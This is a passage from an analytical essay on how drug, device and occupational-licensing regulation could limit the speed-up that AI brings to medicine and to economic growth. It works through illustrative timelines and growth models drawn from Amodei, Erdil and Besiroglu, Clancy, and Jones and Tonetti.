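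Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and many of his senior officials left too, including Walsh. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted a former FDA official who found it unclear who was leading the agency's work on AI. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer, became acting commissioner and then resigned, effective 4 December, according to BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down*. The White House named Sara Brenner as the next acting head two weeks after withdrawing its nominee for the permanent post. According to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*, the Senate is increasingly unlikely to confirm a permanent commissioner because Democrats take control of it in January.

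The turnover matters because Makary introduced many of his reforms through press releases, podcasts and articles. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, calls this "podium policy" and warns that a successor could easily reverse it. She thinks the FDA may go back to requiring two trials in most cases. A company that starts Phase III now might not apply for approval until about 2030. If it runs one trial and the FDA then asks for another, it could lose three years, so a cautious company will run two trials anyway and the reform will save it little time.

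Congress could make some of the changes last. The FDA's user fees expire at the end of September 2027, and the law that renews them could include new deadlines or standards of evidence. The fees have lasted since 1992, through several changes of president.

### Why trials move abroad more easily than sales

Companies can avoid waiting for FDA reform by starting tests in another country. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews an early trial, and the company then notifies the national regulator, which does not examine the study data before the trial starts. The company can treat its first volunteer within five to six weeks and recover up to 43.5 percent of its research costs through the tax system.

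China's advantage probably comes more from recruiting trial patients quickly than from official deadlines. Chinese hospitals treat many patients who have not yet had any other therapy, and they can fill a trial two to three times as fast as American ones, according to FDA figures that Mondaq cites. China's regulator now offers to review some innovative drugs within 30 working days, half the earlier limit, but that is about six weeks, still longer than the FDA's 30 calendar days. By 2024 China accounted for 39 percent of all newly registered trials.

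A Phase I trial needs only a few dozen people, who can live almost anywhere, and the FDA will generally accept results from abroad. The company could test the bone pill's safety in Melbourne and continue the programme in the United States. But it can't use an Australian approval to sell the pill to Americans, who account for more than 40 percent of the world's spending on medicines. To reach most of the market, the company needs approval from several regulators, and it will usually design its large trials to satisfy the strictest of them.

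The FDA is less willing to rely on foreign data from later trials. In 2022 it declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly, because they had run the main trial only in China. The agency wanted a trial that included patients like those in America and compared the drug with the treatment they would normally get. Moving Phase I abroad can therefore save only months of a decade-long process.

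Foreign competition can still change the rules at home. The health department justifies Operation TrialBlazer largely by pointing to the loss of trials to China, which is the kind of rivalry that Erdil and Besiroglu expect to weaken regulation. So far, the rivalry has mostly affected rules on early testing, which companies can avoid by running trials abroad. It puts less pressure on the standards for selling treatments in the United States, because companies must meet those to reach American patients wherever they run their trials.

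Very small jurisdictions have tried to attract patients. Próspera, a business zone with its own regulations on a Honduran island, hosted a company that sold an experimental gene therapy for about $25,000. Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional. Such zones may help patients who can afford to travel, but a company that needs years to recover its investment also depends on the local law staying in place for that long.

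### Experimental treatment in American states

After about 40 American states had passed "right to try" laws for experimental drugs, Congress passed a national version in 2018. It lets people with life-threatening diseases take a drug without the FDA's permission once the drug has completed Phase I trials. Few patients are known to have used the law. The main obstacle is that companies don't have to supply the drug, and many refuse because a death outside the trial could complicate their application for approval. The FDA's permission had seldom been an obstacle, because the agency already approved nearly all requests under an older programme.

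Montana went further in 2025 by allowing licensed clinics to offer drugs that have completed only Phase I, even to patients who aren't dying. The bone pill might qualify a year or two after its first human test. But federal law restricts shipping unapproved drugs between states, and insurers would have little reason to pay. Patients would also be buying a drug that nobody had shown to prevent fractures. If many people bought it, the company might struggle to find volunteers for a trial in which half would get a placebo.

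States have more power over licensing because they set most of the restrictions. If Utah's prescribing pilots go well and the FDA still doesn't intervene, other states can copy them within a year or two, much faster than anyone could change national drug law. Illinois, by contrast, has banned AI therapy, so people's access is likely to depend on where they live.

### Accidents and job losses

Rules can also become stricter. Erdil and Besiroglu think effective regulation is more likely if AI systems fail publicly and on a large scale. American drug law has mostly developed this way. In late 1937, a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. By the following June, Congress had required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The 1962 law began as a bill mainly about drug prices and was making little progress until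 newspapers reported on thalidomide that July. President Kennedy signed it in October. Congress acted within a year of each disaster, whereas the ban on supersonic flight lasted half a century.

AI could make a strict response more likely because many products depend on the same few models. If an app that prescribes acne cream missed a dangerous drug interaction, regulators would have good reason to suspect every other app built on the same model. A state might then suspend all of them, including those with good safety records.

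Job losses could have a similar effect even without an accident. California's legislature voted by large majorities in 2023, and again in 2024, to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both bills. India's transport minister said in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. In Olson's terms, dismissed workers have a lot at stake and know what they have lost, while the many customers who would get cheaper deliveries would barely notice the benefit.

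The speed of job losses probably matters as much as their size. If a career lasts about 35 years, roughly 3 percent of an occupation's workers retire each year, and employers can shrink the occupation at that rate without dismissing anyone by not replacing retirees. If AI let employers do without 20 percent of the workers each year, they would have to dismiss most of those people or wait for retirements. The faster AI replaces workers, the more dismissals there will be, and the more support for laws to prevent them.

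## How many years could regulation add?

Suppose a drug takes ten years from the first laboratory work to approval: 3.5 years before anyone tests it in people, then 6.5 years of trials and review. These are round numbers for illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total is

3.5 / 10 + 6.5 = 6.85 years

The whole process is then only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the laboratory work took no time, the process would still take 6.5 years. The table shows what happens if the second part also gets shorter.

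| What changes | Before human testing | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 10 years | none |
| Laboratory work ten times faster | 0.35 | 6.5 | 6.85 | 1.5 times |
| Same, with trials and review 30% shorter | 0.35 | 4.55 | 4.9 | 2 times |
| Same, with trials and review in one year | 0.35 | 1 | 1.35 | 7.4 times |

Speeding up laboratory work tenfold would not make drug development as a whole ten times faster. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the lawyer Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi discuss an Anthropic model meant to help researchers design drugs ten times faster. They calculate that if the whole process from idea to pharmacy sped up that much, it would take little more than a year instead of 10 to 15. But they expect testing and approval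 to determine how long it takes.

The example favors AI somewhat because it gives laboratory work over a third of the total time. In a policy paper, OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. From 2011 to 2020, the laboratory stage averaged 2.6 years, and trials and review averaged 10.5. With those averages, making laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total from 13.1 years to 10.8, so the whole process would be only 1.2 times as fast.

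Reported savings so far are smaller than the example assumes. The consultancy BCG puts them at 20 to 45 percent of discovery time and 10 to 20 percent of the time needed to run trials. If those savings applied to the whole of each stage, the ten years would shrink to between 7.1 and 8.7. Even that may be too optimistic, because BCG's figures come from selected examples among its own clients.

### How much of the remaining time is regulation?

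Doctors and insurers would want trials even without regulation, so most of the 6.5 years between the first volunteer and approval is not regulatory delay. The FDA's review and the discussions before large trials take about 18 percent of that period, or 1.2 years. If doctors would prescribe a drug on its Phase II results, regulation would also account for Phase III, which together with the review takes about 44 percent of the period, or 2.9 years. So regulation plausibly adds one to three years to an ordinary drug in this example, depending mainly on how much evidence doctors would demand without it.

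AI could increase the regulatory delay without any change in the rules, by producing more effective drugs. Suppose a pill works so well that doctors and insurers would accept it after one year of testing, but the regulator still requires the usual 6.5 years. The requirement then adds 5.5 years. The same requirement adds little delay when a drug is weak, because everyone wants the large trial anyway.

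Epstein and Niazi propose that every major evidence requirement should specify the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. Their example is biosimilars, near copies of complex biological medicines, for which laboratory comparisons can sometimes replace another effectiveness trial. A drug aimed at an untested cause of Alzheimer's disease would still need a full trial, even if the model that designed it predicted success with high confidence. Their rule would therefore save years on some drugs and no time on others, so any uniform cut, such as the 30 percent in the table, is a simplification.

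### When one trial has to follow another

A new kind of treatment often fails in its first form, and researchers need results from patients to improve it. Teslo describes this happening with CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient's blood, engineer them to recognise a protein on cancer cells, and put them back.

The first versions of the T-cell therapy entered human testing in the mid-2000s. They killed tumour cells in the laboratory but produced no lasting responses in patients. Measurements of patients' blood showed that the engineered cells reached the cancer and attacked it, then dwindled. T cells need a second activation signal to keep working, and the first design supplied only one. A group at the University of Pennsylvania tested a design with both signals and reported in 2011 that the cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold. The group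 then tried the therapy in children with an aggressive leukaemia. A later trial, in which 82 percent of patients went into complete remission, led to the first approval in 2017.

That took roughly twelve years, and much of the learning came from trials in patients. Faster laboratory work alone would have helped only between trials. But immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal, so a capable AI system might have included that signal in the first design and saved a round of trials. The designers were surprised that such a small dose worked so well, which suggests that AI could not have replaced every trial.

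If each round had to go through the whole process, the example would give these totals in years:

| Rounds in sequence | Today | Faster laboratory | Same, with trials and review 30% shorter | Same, with trials and review in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 30 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 34.3 | 24.5 | 6.8 |

Slow human testing takes 5.5 years longer than fast testing for one round and 16.5 years longer for three. Within a decade, a field that sped up only its laboratory work could complete one round, while a field that also had one-year trials could complete seven.

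Progress takes less time than the table shows when researchers can learn enough from small trials. Some early CAR-T studies enrolled fewer than ten people. With the faster laboratory, two early rounds at the Phase I average of 2.3 years each, followed by one full round, would take about 12 years instead of 20.6. Rules on small early trials matter more in such a field than for a single drug, because researchers face them in every round. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian sites can start treating patients in about half the time American sites take. A rule change that saved six months at the start of each trial would save a year and a half over three rounds.

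### Ten times as many candidates

All of this assumes that a drug can start its trial as soon as it is ready. If the number of trials is limited, the yearly output of new drugs is

approvals = drugs entering human testing × share that succeeds

In 2025, 79 new substances reached patients worldwide, according to Roland. At the usual success rate of 8 percent, that means about 1,000 drugs enter human testing each year. If AI produces 10,000 candidates a year but hospitals can still test only 1,000, about 80 will reach patients. The extra candidates help only if companies can tell which are best, which would raise the success rate.

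Even a higher success rate helps less than the formula suggests, because more drugs get past the early trials and into the large ones, which use most of the patients, staff and money. The three phases cost an average of $25 million, $59 million and $255 million per drug, so testing 1,000 drugs at today's success rates costs about $94 billion. The next table holds that total fixed to give a rough idea of the effect.

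| What changes | Drugs entering human testing | Approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 80 |
| Phase I success rises from 52% to 75% | 755 | 87 |
| Phase III trials cost half as much | 1,257 | 100 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 710 | 113 |
| Phase II success doubles and Phase III trials cost half as much | 1,000 | 159 |
| Every drug succeeds | 278 | 278 |

The second row uses the Phase I success rate that IQVIA found among small companies using AI. That rate would raise approvals by only 9 percent, because most of the extra drugs that passed Phase I would fail in later, more expensive trials. Even if no drug failed, approvals would rise to only about three and a half times their current number if each drug still needed trials of the present size. Getting ten times as many drugs would require better candidates and either smaller trials or many more places in them.

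Trial capacity seems tight, though not fixed. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* finds that more than half of trial sites report limits on how much work they can take on, and that trials have lengthened by more than a third in a decade. Roland names enrolment as a critical reason they lengthened in 2025. More money has not solved the problem so far. According to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), American drug companies' research spending rose from $2 billion in 1980 to $96 billion in 2023, with no corresponding rise in new drugs. That is more than a tenfold increase even after inflation. Some of the money paid for more demanding trials rather than more trials.

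There is also no sign yet of a tenfold increase in drug candidates. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) cites a proprietary survey suggesting that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10 percent in three to five years. The trial system could probably absorb that. Sceptics quoted in the piece think the failure rate could stay near 90 percent, in which case 10 percent more programmes would add only about eight drugs a year.

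### The backlog and the burst

The backlog that Amodei fears in the approval process would probably start at the hospitals that run trials, not at the FDA. Of every 1,000 drugs that enter human testing today, only about 87 reach an application for approval. The FDA would receive a surge of requests to start trials, but applications for approval would surge only if more trials ran or more drugs succeeded.

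Suppose AI doubles the number of drugs worth testing to 2,000 a year, while hospitals can still start testing only 1,000. After five years, 5,000 drugs are waiting, and at that rate a new one would wait five years. Governments and companies then triple capacity to 3,000 a year. New drugs take up 2,000 of those places, so the queue shrinks by 1,000 a year and disappears after five more years.

Patients would see no change for the first 6.5 years, while the extra drugs went through trials and review. Approvals would stay at 80 a year during that time, then rise to 240 a year for five years and settle at 160. The rise would begin more than eleven years after the queue started to form. In practice it would be smaller, because patents run out while drugs wait and companies would abandon many of them. Much of the backlog would therefore be projects that nobody pursued, and regulators could not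 approve those later.

Lighter evidence rules would have a much quicker effect. About 150 drugs enter Phase III each year and stay there for an average of 3.3 years, so about 500 are in it at any time. If regulators suddenly accepted Phase II evidence, companies could sell all 500, which is more than six years' worth of ordinary approvals. At present success rates, only about 265 of them would have won approval under the old rules. Doctors would get those drugs years earlier, but couldn't easily distinguish them from the other 235.

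Faster review also produces a temporary burst of approvals, because it clears the drugs already waiting. After that, approvals depend again on how many drugs finish their trials. The FDA's record roughly fits this pattern. It approved about 25 new drugs a year in the early 1990s, 53 in 1996 after user fees paid for more reviewers, and only 17 in 2002. Other things also affected these numbers, including how many drugs companies had ready.

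### Forecasts for medicine

Amodei bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years on the rate of discovery. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool. Amodei concludes that more intelligence could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

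The delay per drug determines how much of this progress reaches patients. Suppose biology advances at ten times its normal speed for ten years, trials have unlimited capacity and every treatment needs only one round. If a drug takes 6.85 years, patients at the end of the decade will have treatments based on discoveries from only the first 3.15 years, or about 31 years' worth of ordinary progress. Laboratories could then meet Amodei's forecast while patients received about a third of the benefit. With 4.9 years per drug, patients would have about 51 years' worth, and with 1.35 years, about 86.

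His estimate of about one year per drug also doesn't cover all the delays after approval. He told Patel that getting the COVID-19 vaccines to everyone took a year and a half, and that polio persists in some remote places 50 years after a vaccine became available. He worries less about rich countries, where he thinks regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and makes a lot of money. But he is a little worried that approval there will be too slow, and he supports reforming it.

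In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty doubts the first step of the forecast. Inserting new DNA into cells, which most experiments in molecular biology require, can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Laboratories also lose time to problems that a computer could hardly foresee. One research group took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling its experiment. This objection matters a good deal for the overall rate of discovery but less for the time one drug takes. If AI made the laboratory stage twice as fast instead of ten times as fast, the drug would take 8.25 years rather than 6.85.

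Teslo's objection is about human testing, the larger part of the calculation. She gives no figure for the total, but if recruitment, follow-up and paperwork stay as slow as they are now, the drug would still take nearly seven years. Assuming 6.5 years of human testing instead of one adds 5.5 years to the estimate, four times the difference made by the disagreement about laboratories. The length of testing also affects how many rounds fit into a decade. Amodei expects a treatment to need "a few tries", and three tries of 1.35 years each fit easily within his forecast, whereas three rounds at today's pace of testing would take about 20 years.

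Experts disagree widely about how much AI will contribute to drug discovery by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. The most optimistic quarter expected more than half, and the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10 percent. The panel made these forecasts in 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI. But a drug that takes 6.85 years to reach approval must be under way by early 2033 to be approved by the end of 2039, so slow trials would leave AI much less time to take over discovery.

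The question also measures something different from what Amodei predicts. If AI discovered every new drug approved in 2040 but the total stayed at 80 a year, the optimists on the panel would be right even though medicine was advancing no faster than before.

For most drugs that start development in the next few years, a total of five to seven years looks more realistic than one year. AI has not yet been shown to raise success rates in Phase II, and the FDA's reforms mostly don't change the time spent recruiting and following patients. A treatment with a large, quick effect could take much less time, as imatinib did, while one that prevents a slowly developing disease would probably take longer.

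### Drugs, devices and licensed work

The delay from regulation varies even more between kinds of product than between forecasts for medicine. For drugs, the low case assumes that trials and review become 30 percent shorter and that regulation still accounts for 18 percent of that time. The high case is the strong pill that doctors would accept after a year. Both cases use the example's 6.5 years of human testing and review. With the longer averages for 2011 to 2020, both estimates would be at least 60 percent higher.

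For devices, the low case is software similar to an existing product, which the FDA clears within its 90-day target and hospitals buy without being paid separately for using it. The high case is a new kind of device that spends a year in review and then waits four years for a Medicare price. LumineticsCore waited nearly that long for its price. The high case probably overstates the delay from regulation because it counts the whole wait for a price as regulatory.

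Licensed work has no typical regulatory delay. The low case assumes other states copy Utah's pilots within a year or two. The high case is based on nurse practitioners, who still lack full independence in almost half of states after 60 years. Counting years of delay also leaves out the time doctors spend checking software that has only partial permission to act alone.

| Field | Present lag | Part plausibly due to regulation | Low case | High case | Strength of evidence |
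|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6.5 years from first volunteer to approval in the example; about 9 to 10.5 in most averages | 1 to 3 years of the 6.5 | 1 year | 5.5 years | Good on review times, weak on what doctors would accept without the rules |
| Devices | 5 months to about 2 years for authorisation; sometimes 4 more for payment | Most of the review and some of the wait for payment | 3 months | 5 years | Good on review times, weak on payment, where the high case rests on one product |
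| Licensed work | Open-ended in most states; in Utah, doctors still checked every AI renewal after seven months | Most of it, once the software is good enough | 1 to 2 years | Decades | Weak: a few pilots and comparisons with human professions |

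## Could slow regulated sectors hold back the whole economy?

If one drug arrives five years late, the patients who need it suffer, but economic growth hardly changes. Regulation could hold back growth only if it slowed several large sectors at once and people still needed what those sectors produce, however cheap everything else became. Economists who accept that AI will be very capable still disagree about whether such delays would prevent explosive growth.

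### Why slow sectors take more of the money

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live music keeps getting more expensive. Four musicians need as long to play a string quartet today as they did in 1800, while a factory worker produces far more in an hour. As factory wages rise, orchestras have to raise pay too, or their players will find other work. The players don't produce any more than before, so each concert costs more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease and find it in teaching, nursing and other work that is hard to speed up.

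Suppose an economy produces only goods and care, each unit takes an hour of work, and people always want equal amounts of both. With 100 hours of work, they get 50 units of each. Then machines let a worker make ten goods in an hour. One unit of each now takes 1.1 hours, so people get 91 units of each. Care used to take half of all work and spending and now takes 91 percent. Output has risen by 82 percent, although goods became ten times easier to make. If goods took no work to make, output would only double.

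In Baumol's examples, the work is slow because nobody knows how to do it faster. A law that keeps machines out of care work would have the same effect, even if the machines were good at it.

### Dourado's four sectors

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado argued that AI might change daily life without doing much for the economy. He looked at housing, energy, transport and health, and found that the biggest obstacles in each had little to do with computing. Local land-use rules drive up the cost of housing in large American cities. Developers of power plants and transmission lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the government had opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person. In health, he cited a report that clinical trial costs rose from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, though he attributed most of the increase to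 the industry's own dysfunction.

Dourado expects AI to transform the media, where nobody needs a permit, but the media make up only about 2 percent of world output. His main evidence is that the internet and the smartphone also changed how people live, while American productivity grew slowly except between about 1995 and 2005.

By official American statistics, health care makes up about 18 percent of national output, housing around 16 percent (counting new building, rents and the estimated value of living in one's own home), transport 8 or 9 percent and energy roughly 6. Some spending, such as petrol, counts as both transport and energy, so the four sectors together come to somewhat under half. Regulation doesn't slow all of this. Much housing spending is for homes that already exist, and hospitals employ many people whose work needs no licence, so two fifths of the economy is a generous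 estimate of the part that rules could hold back.

Some of Dourado's examples have weakened since he wrote. The American government has ordered an end to the ban on supersonic flight over land, and driverless trucks carry freight in Texas. Solar panels and batteries have kept getting cheaper despite permit requirements. A country that builds power plants quickly could also take energy-intensive industries from slower countries.

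Another objection is that productivity statistics miss much of the value of free products such as search engines and online encyclopedias. If so, they would also miss much of the value of free AI services, so the objection doesn't support predictions of a surge in measured output.

The most serious objection is that the internet is the wrong comparison. The internet helped people work but rarely replaced them, whereas AI that could do most jobs would act like a huge increase in the number of workers. Standard growth theory predicts much faster growth in that case. The question is then how much it matters if the law bars AI from part of the economy.

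### What happens if the law reserves some tasks for people?

Erdil and Besiroglu offer a simple model that can answer this. Output depends on a large number of tasks, all equally important, and on how much work goes into each:

Y = A × (average of Iᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, A is general productivity and Iᵢ is the input to task i, such as hours of work. The parameter ρ sets how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so the economy needs all of them. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest tasks limit output.

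Now suppose AI takes over every task except a fraction f.

1. Before AI, people spread their total input I evenly. Each task gets I, so output is A × I.
2. AI then supplies unlimited input to its share of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, an unlimited number raised to the power ρ is zero, so those tasks drop out of the average and no longer limit anything.
3. People move to the tasks that remain. The same total input now covers only a fraction f of the tasks, so each gets I / f.
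4. Output becomes A × [f × (I / f)^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to A × I × f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Output therefore rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where f is the share of tasks people keep. If ρ is −1 and people keep a tenth of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 0.1⁻², or 100. If they keep a fifth, it rises by a factor of 25.

Erdil and Besiroglu use f for tasks that AI cannot do cheaply, but the same arithmetic applies to tasks that the law reserves for people. Twenty-two percent of employed Americans hold a government licence, but they also do much work that doesn't require one, so a fifth is probably too high for licensing alone. Other rules and contracts also reserve some work for people.

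The third step matters a great deal when the law is what protects the tasks. A programmer who loses her job to AI can't start treating patients the next week. She would need years of training, and medical schools and hospitals offer a limited number of places. If nobody can move into the protected tasks, each still gets only I, and the rise in output is

f^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −1, this is only 10 for a tenth of the tasks and 5 for a fifth. Licensing therefore holds output back both by keeping AI out of the protected work and by keeping out the people whom AI has replaced elsewhere.

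Reality would lie between the two cases. If the licensed professions grew by 3 percent a year for 20 years, they would have 1.8 times as many workers, and the tenfold rise would become eighteenfold. The result would also be larger if AI helped licensed workers without replacing them. On rough assumptions, doctors in Utah's prescribing pilot could handle 2.2 times as many requests while still checking every renewal. If all protected work sped up that much, every result would be 2.2 times as large.

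The table adds a more pessimistic value of ρ, which some economists prefer, and a row in which the protected share is as large as the combined share of Dourado's four sectors.

| Share of tasks kept to people | ρ = −1, workers can move | ρ = −1, workers can't move | ρ = −2.3, workers can move | ρ = −2.3, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |
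| 20% | 25 times | 5 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 6.3 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 times | 1.5 times |

Even in the bottom right-hand corner, output rises by half. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth, roughly doubling America's usual growth in income per person. Dourado's claim that stagnation would continue no matter how good AI became is therefore too strong, at least if AI made everything outside the sectors he discusses abundant. But growth would still be nowhere near explosive.

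These numbers show the limits of a simple model and are not forecasts. The assumption of unlimited input matters most. If AI supplied only ten times the old input to the tasks it took over, the hundredfold rise would shrink to tenfold, and the tenfold rise to about fivefold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the number of human workers. They admit that they have no good way to estimate f, and they trust this argument less than their others. In a reply, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls their paper useful as a thought experiment but limited in method.

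### How delay changes the growth rate

A large rise in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly. To find how long a rise can take before its average falls below 30 percent a year, divide the logarithm of the rise by the logarithm of 1.3:

ln 100 / ln 1.3 ≈ 17.6 years

ln 10 / ln 1.3 ≈ 8.8 years

A hundredfold rise averages less than 30 percent growth a year if it takes more than about 18 years, and a tenfold rise does if it takes more than about 9. Blocking workers from protected tasks reduces the total gain and halves the delay needed to keep average growth below 30 percent a year.

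An average growth rate can hide years of much faster growth. A hundredfold rise in output over 25 years averages 20 percent a year, but if a tenfold rise came within five of those years, growth in those five would average 58 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if it reaches 30 percent in a single year, so delay would prevent explosive growth only if it spread the gains fairly evenly. If many governments relaxed their rules at the same time, perhaps after one country had shown that doing so was safe, the gains could arrive together.

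The formula can also be used to calculate how quickly the law would have to open protected tasks to AI. Suppose AI can already do every task, ρ is −1, and people still do a fifth of the tasks only because the law requires it. If workers can move freely between tasks, output grows by 30 percent a year only while the protected share shrinks by about an eighth each year, from 20 percent to 17.5 percent in the first year and to about 5 percent after ten. If workers can't move, the share has to shrink by 23 percent a year, to about 1.5 percent after ten years. Licensing law has rarely changed that fast. Nurse practitioners, for example, have made slow progress towards independent practice.

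This calculation covers only the gains from opening up protected work. While AI is still spreading through the unprotected part of the economy, growth could be high even if no law changed.

### Clancy against Besiroglu

The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, debated these questions in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks, and asked whether growth would then run at ten or more times its recent rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

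Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line on which every task has to be done. If machines do half the tasks instantly and the people they replace can't do anything else, the line moves no faster, because the other half takes as long as ever. If the displaced workers can retrain, twice as many people work on the remaining tasks, which then take half the time. Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives the same results in the extreme case where plenty of one task can't make up at all for a shortage of another. If f is the share of tasks people still do, the line's speed is multiplied by 1 / f with retraining, which is 2 in this example, and by 1 without it.

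He uses the same picture to explain why past automation didn't speed up growth. Suppose new inventions need 1 percent more work every year because the easy ones are gone, while machines take over 1 percent of the tasks and free 1 percent of the workers. The two changes cancel out and growth stays steady. In his view, explosive growth needs either a much faster pace of automation or machines that can do everything.

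Besiroglu replies that the tasks don't depend on each other so rigidly. Even if AI could never do a quarter of them, he expects output to rise ten- or a hundredfold as AI multiplies what the others produce and workers concentrate on the ones it can't do. With ρ at −1, the formula gives a sixteenfold rise, in line with his estimate, but only a fourfold rise if workers can't switch tasks. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how quickly people can retrain. Clancy later stressed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointing out that a scientist and an entrepreneur have quite different skills, even though both are part of innovation.

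Besiroglu and Clancy also disagree about whether bottlenecks last. Besiroglu expects investors to target whatever is holding growth back, because the most money is there. He adds that past machines each automated a small piece of production, while AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy answers that high wages have always given companies a reason to automate the remaining jobs, yet growth has stayed near 2 percent a year. He expects many small obstacles, including scarce materials, missing data and slow experiments, and thinks they matter because they add up. His legal examples include planning permission, environmental assessments, drug trials, licences and the American rule that people must usually buy cars through a dealer.

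Besiroglu's point about investment seems right for technical bottlenecks but weaker for legal ones. A company can spend money on a better robot hand, but if a statute blocks it, it has to persuade a legislature or find a way round the rule. Besiroglu concedes that the law may keep AI out of medicine and legal practice. He thinks the large gains would create strong pressure to change this, but he isn't confident. Clancy objects that this argument assumes AI is already powerful enough to transform politics, which it might not be if other bottlenecks slowed it first.

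In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clancy said that many poor countries are already in roughly the position we would be in if AI scientists handed us the designs for every technology of the next 50 years. The technologies they use are about 50 years behind America's, and they could copy or buy what already exists and borrow the money to do it. Yet even the best performers have grown by only about 10 percent a year, and perhaps 15 percent in a single year. The few countries that reached 20 percent were nearly always small ones that had found natural resources.

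This is good evidence that knowing how to do something is rarely enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because those countries had to train human workers, whereas companies can run as many copies of a capable AI system as their hardware allows. By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considered any probability from 25 to 75 percent reasonable. In their paper, he and Erdil put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

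### Newer estimates of the bottlenecks

Economists have since tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call them weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. They ask what would happen if AI did some part of the economy's work with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If that part now accounts for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

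(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the same thing as ρ on a different scale. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of −1, and a σ of 0.3 to about −2.3. The formula is the version above in which workers can't move, with 1 − s in place of f.

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. Making it infinitely abundant would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Labour receives around two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or a third of the economy, pays for work that AI could do on a computer. Automating that work with infinite productivity would raise output by 18 percent if σ is 0.3. The result is very sensitive to σ, since output would rise by 50 percent at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. The blog Conversable Economist reports a related estimate by Jones, in which replacing half of all inputs raises output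 by 19 percent. The same formula gives that number if σ is 0.2.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is lower when one input is harder to replace with another. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily companies replace labour with capital, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for how easily one task replaces another. When wages rise, companies give more tasks to machines, which makes the measured elasticity between labour and capital higher than the elasticity between tasks. Companies can't make that switch where the law reserves a task for people, so the elasticity between tasks is probably the better guide to the effect of regulation. Nobody has measured it well for the economy as a whole.

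Jones and Tonetti also estimate that the United States would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. That scenario is close to a legal ban on further automation. They measured automation by asking ChatGPT when machines had taken over each of a long list of tasks, so the estimate is rough, and it falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1. But it suggests that growth depends heavily on bringing machines into new kinds of work, which occupational licensing restricts.

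Jones and Tonetti simulate future economic growth in two cases. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy by that point.

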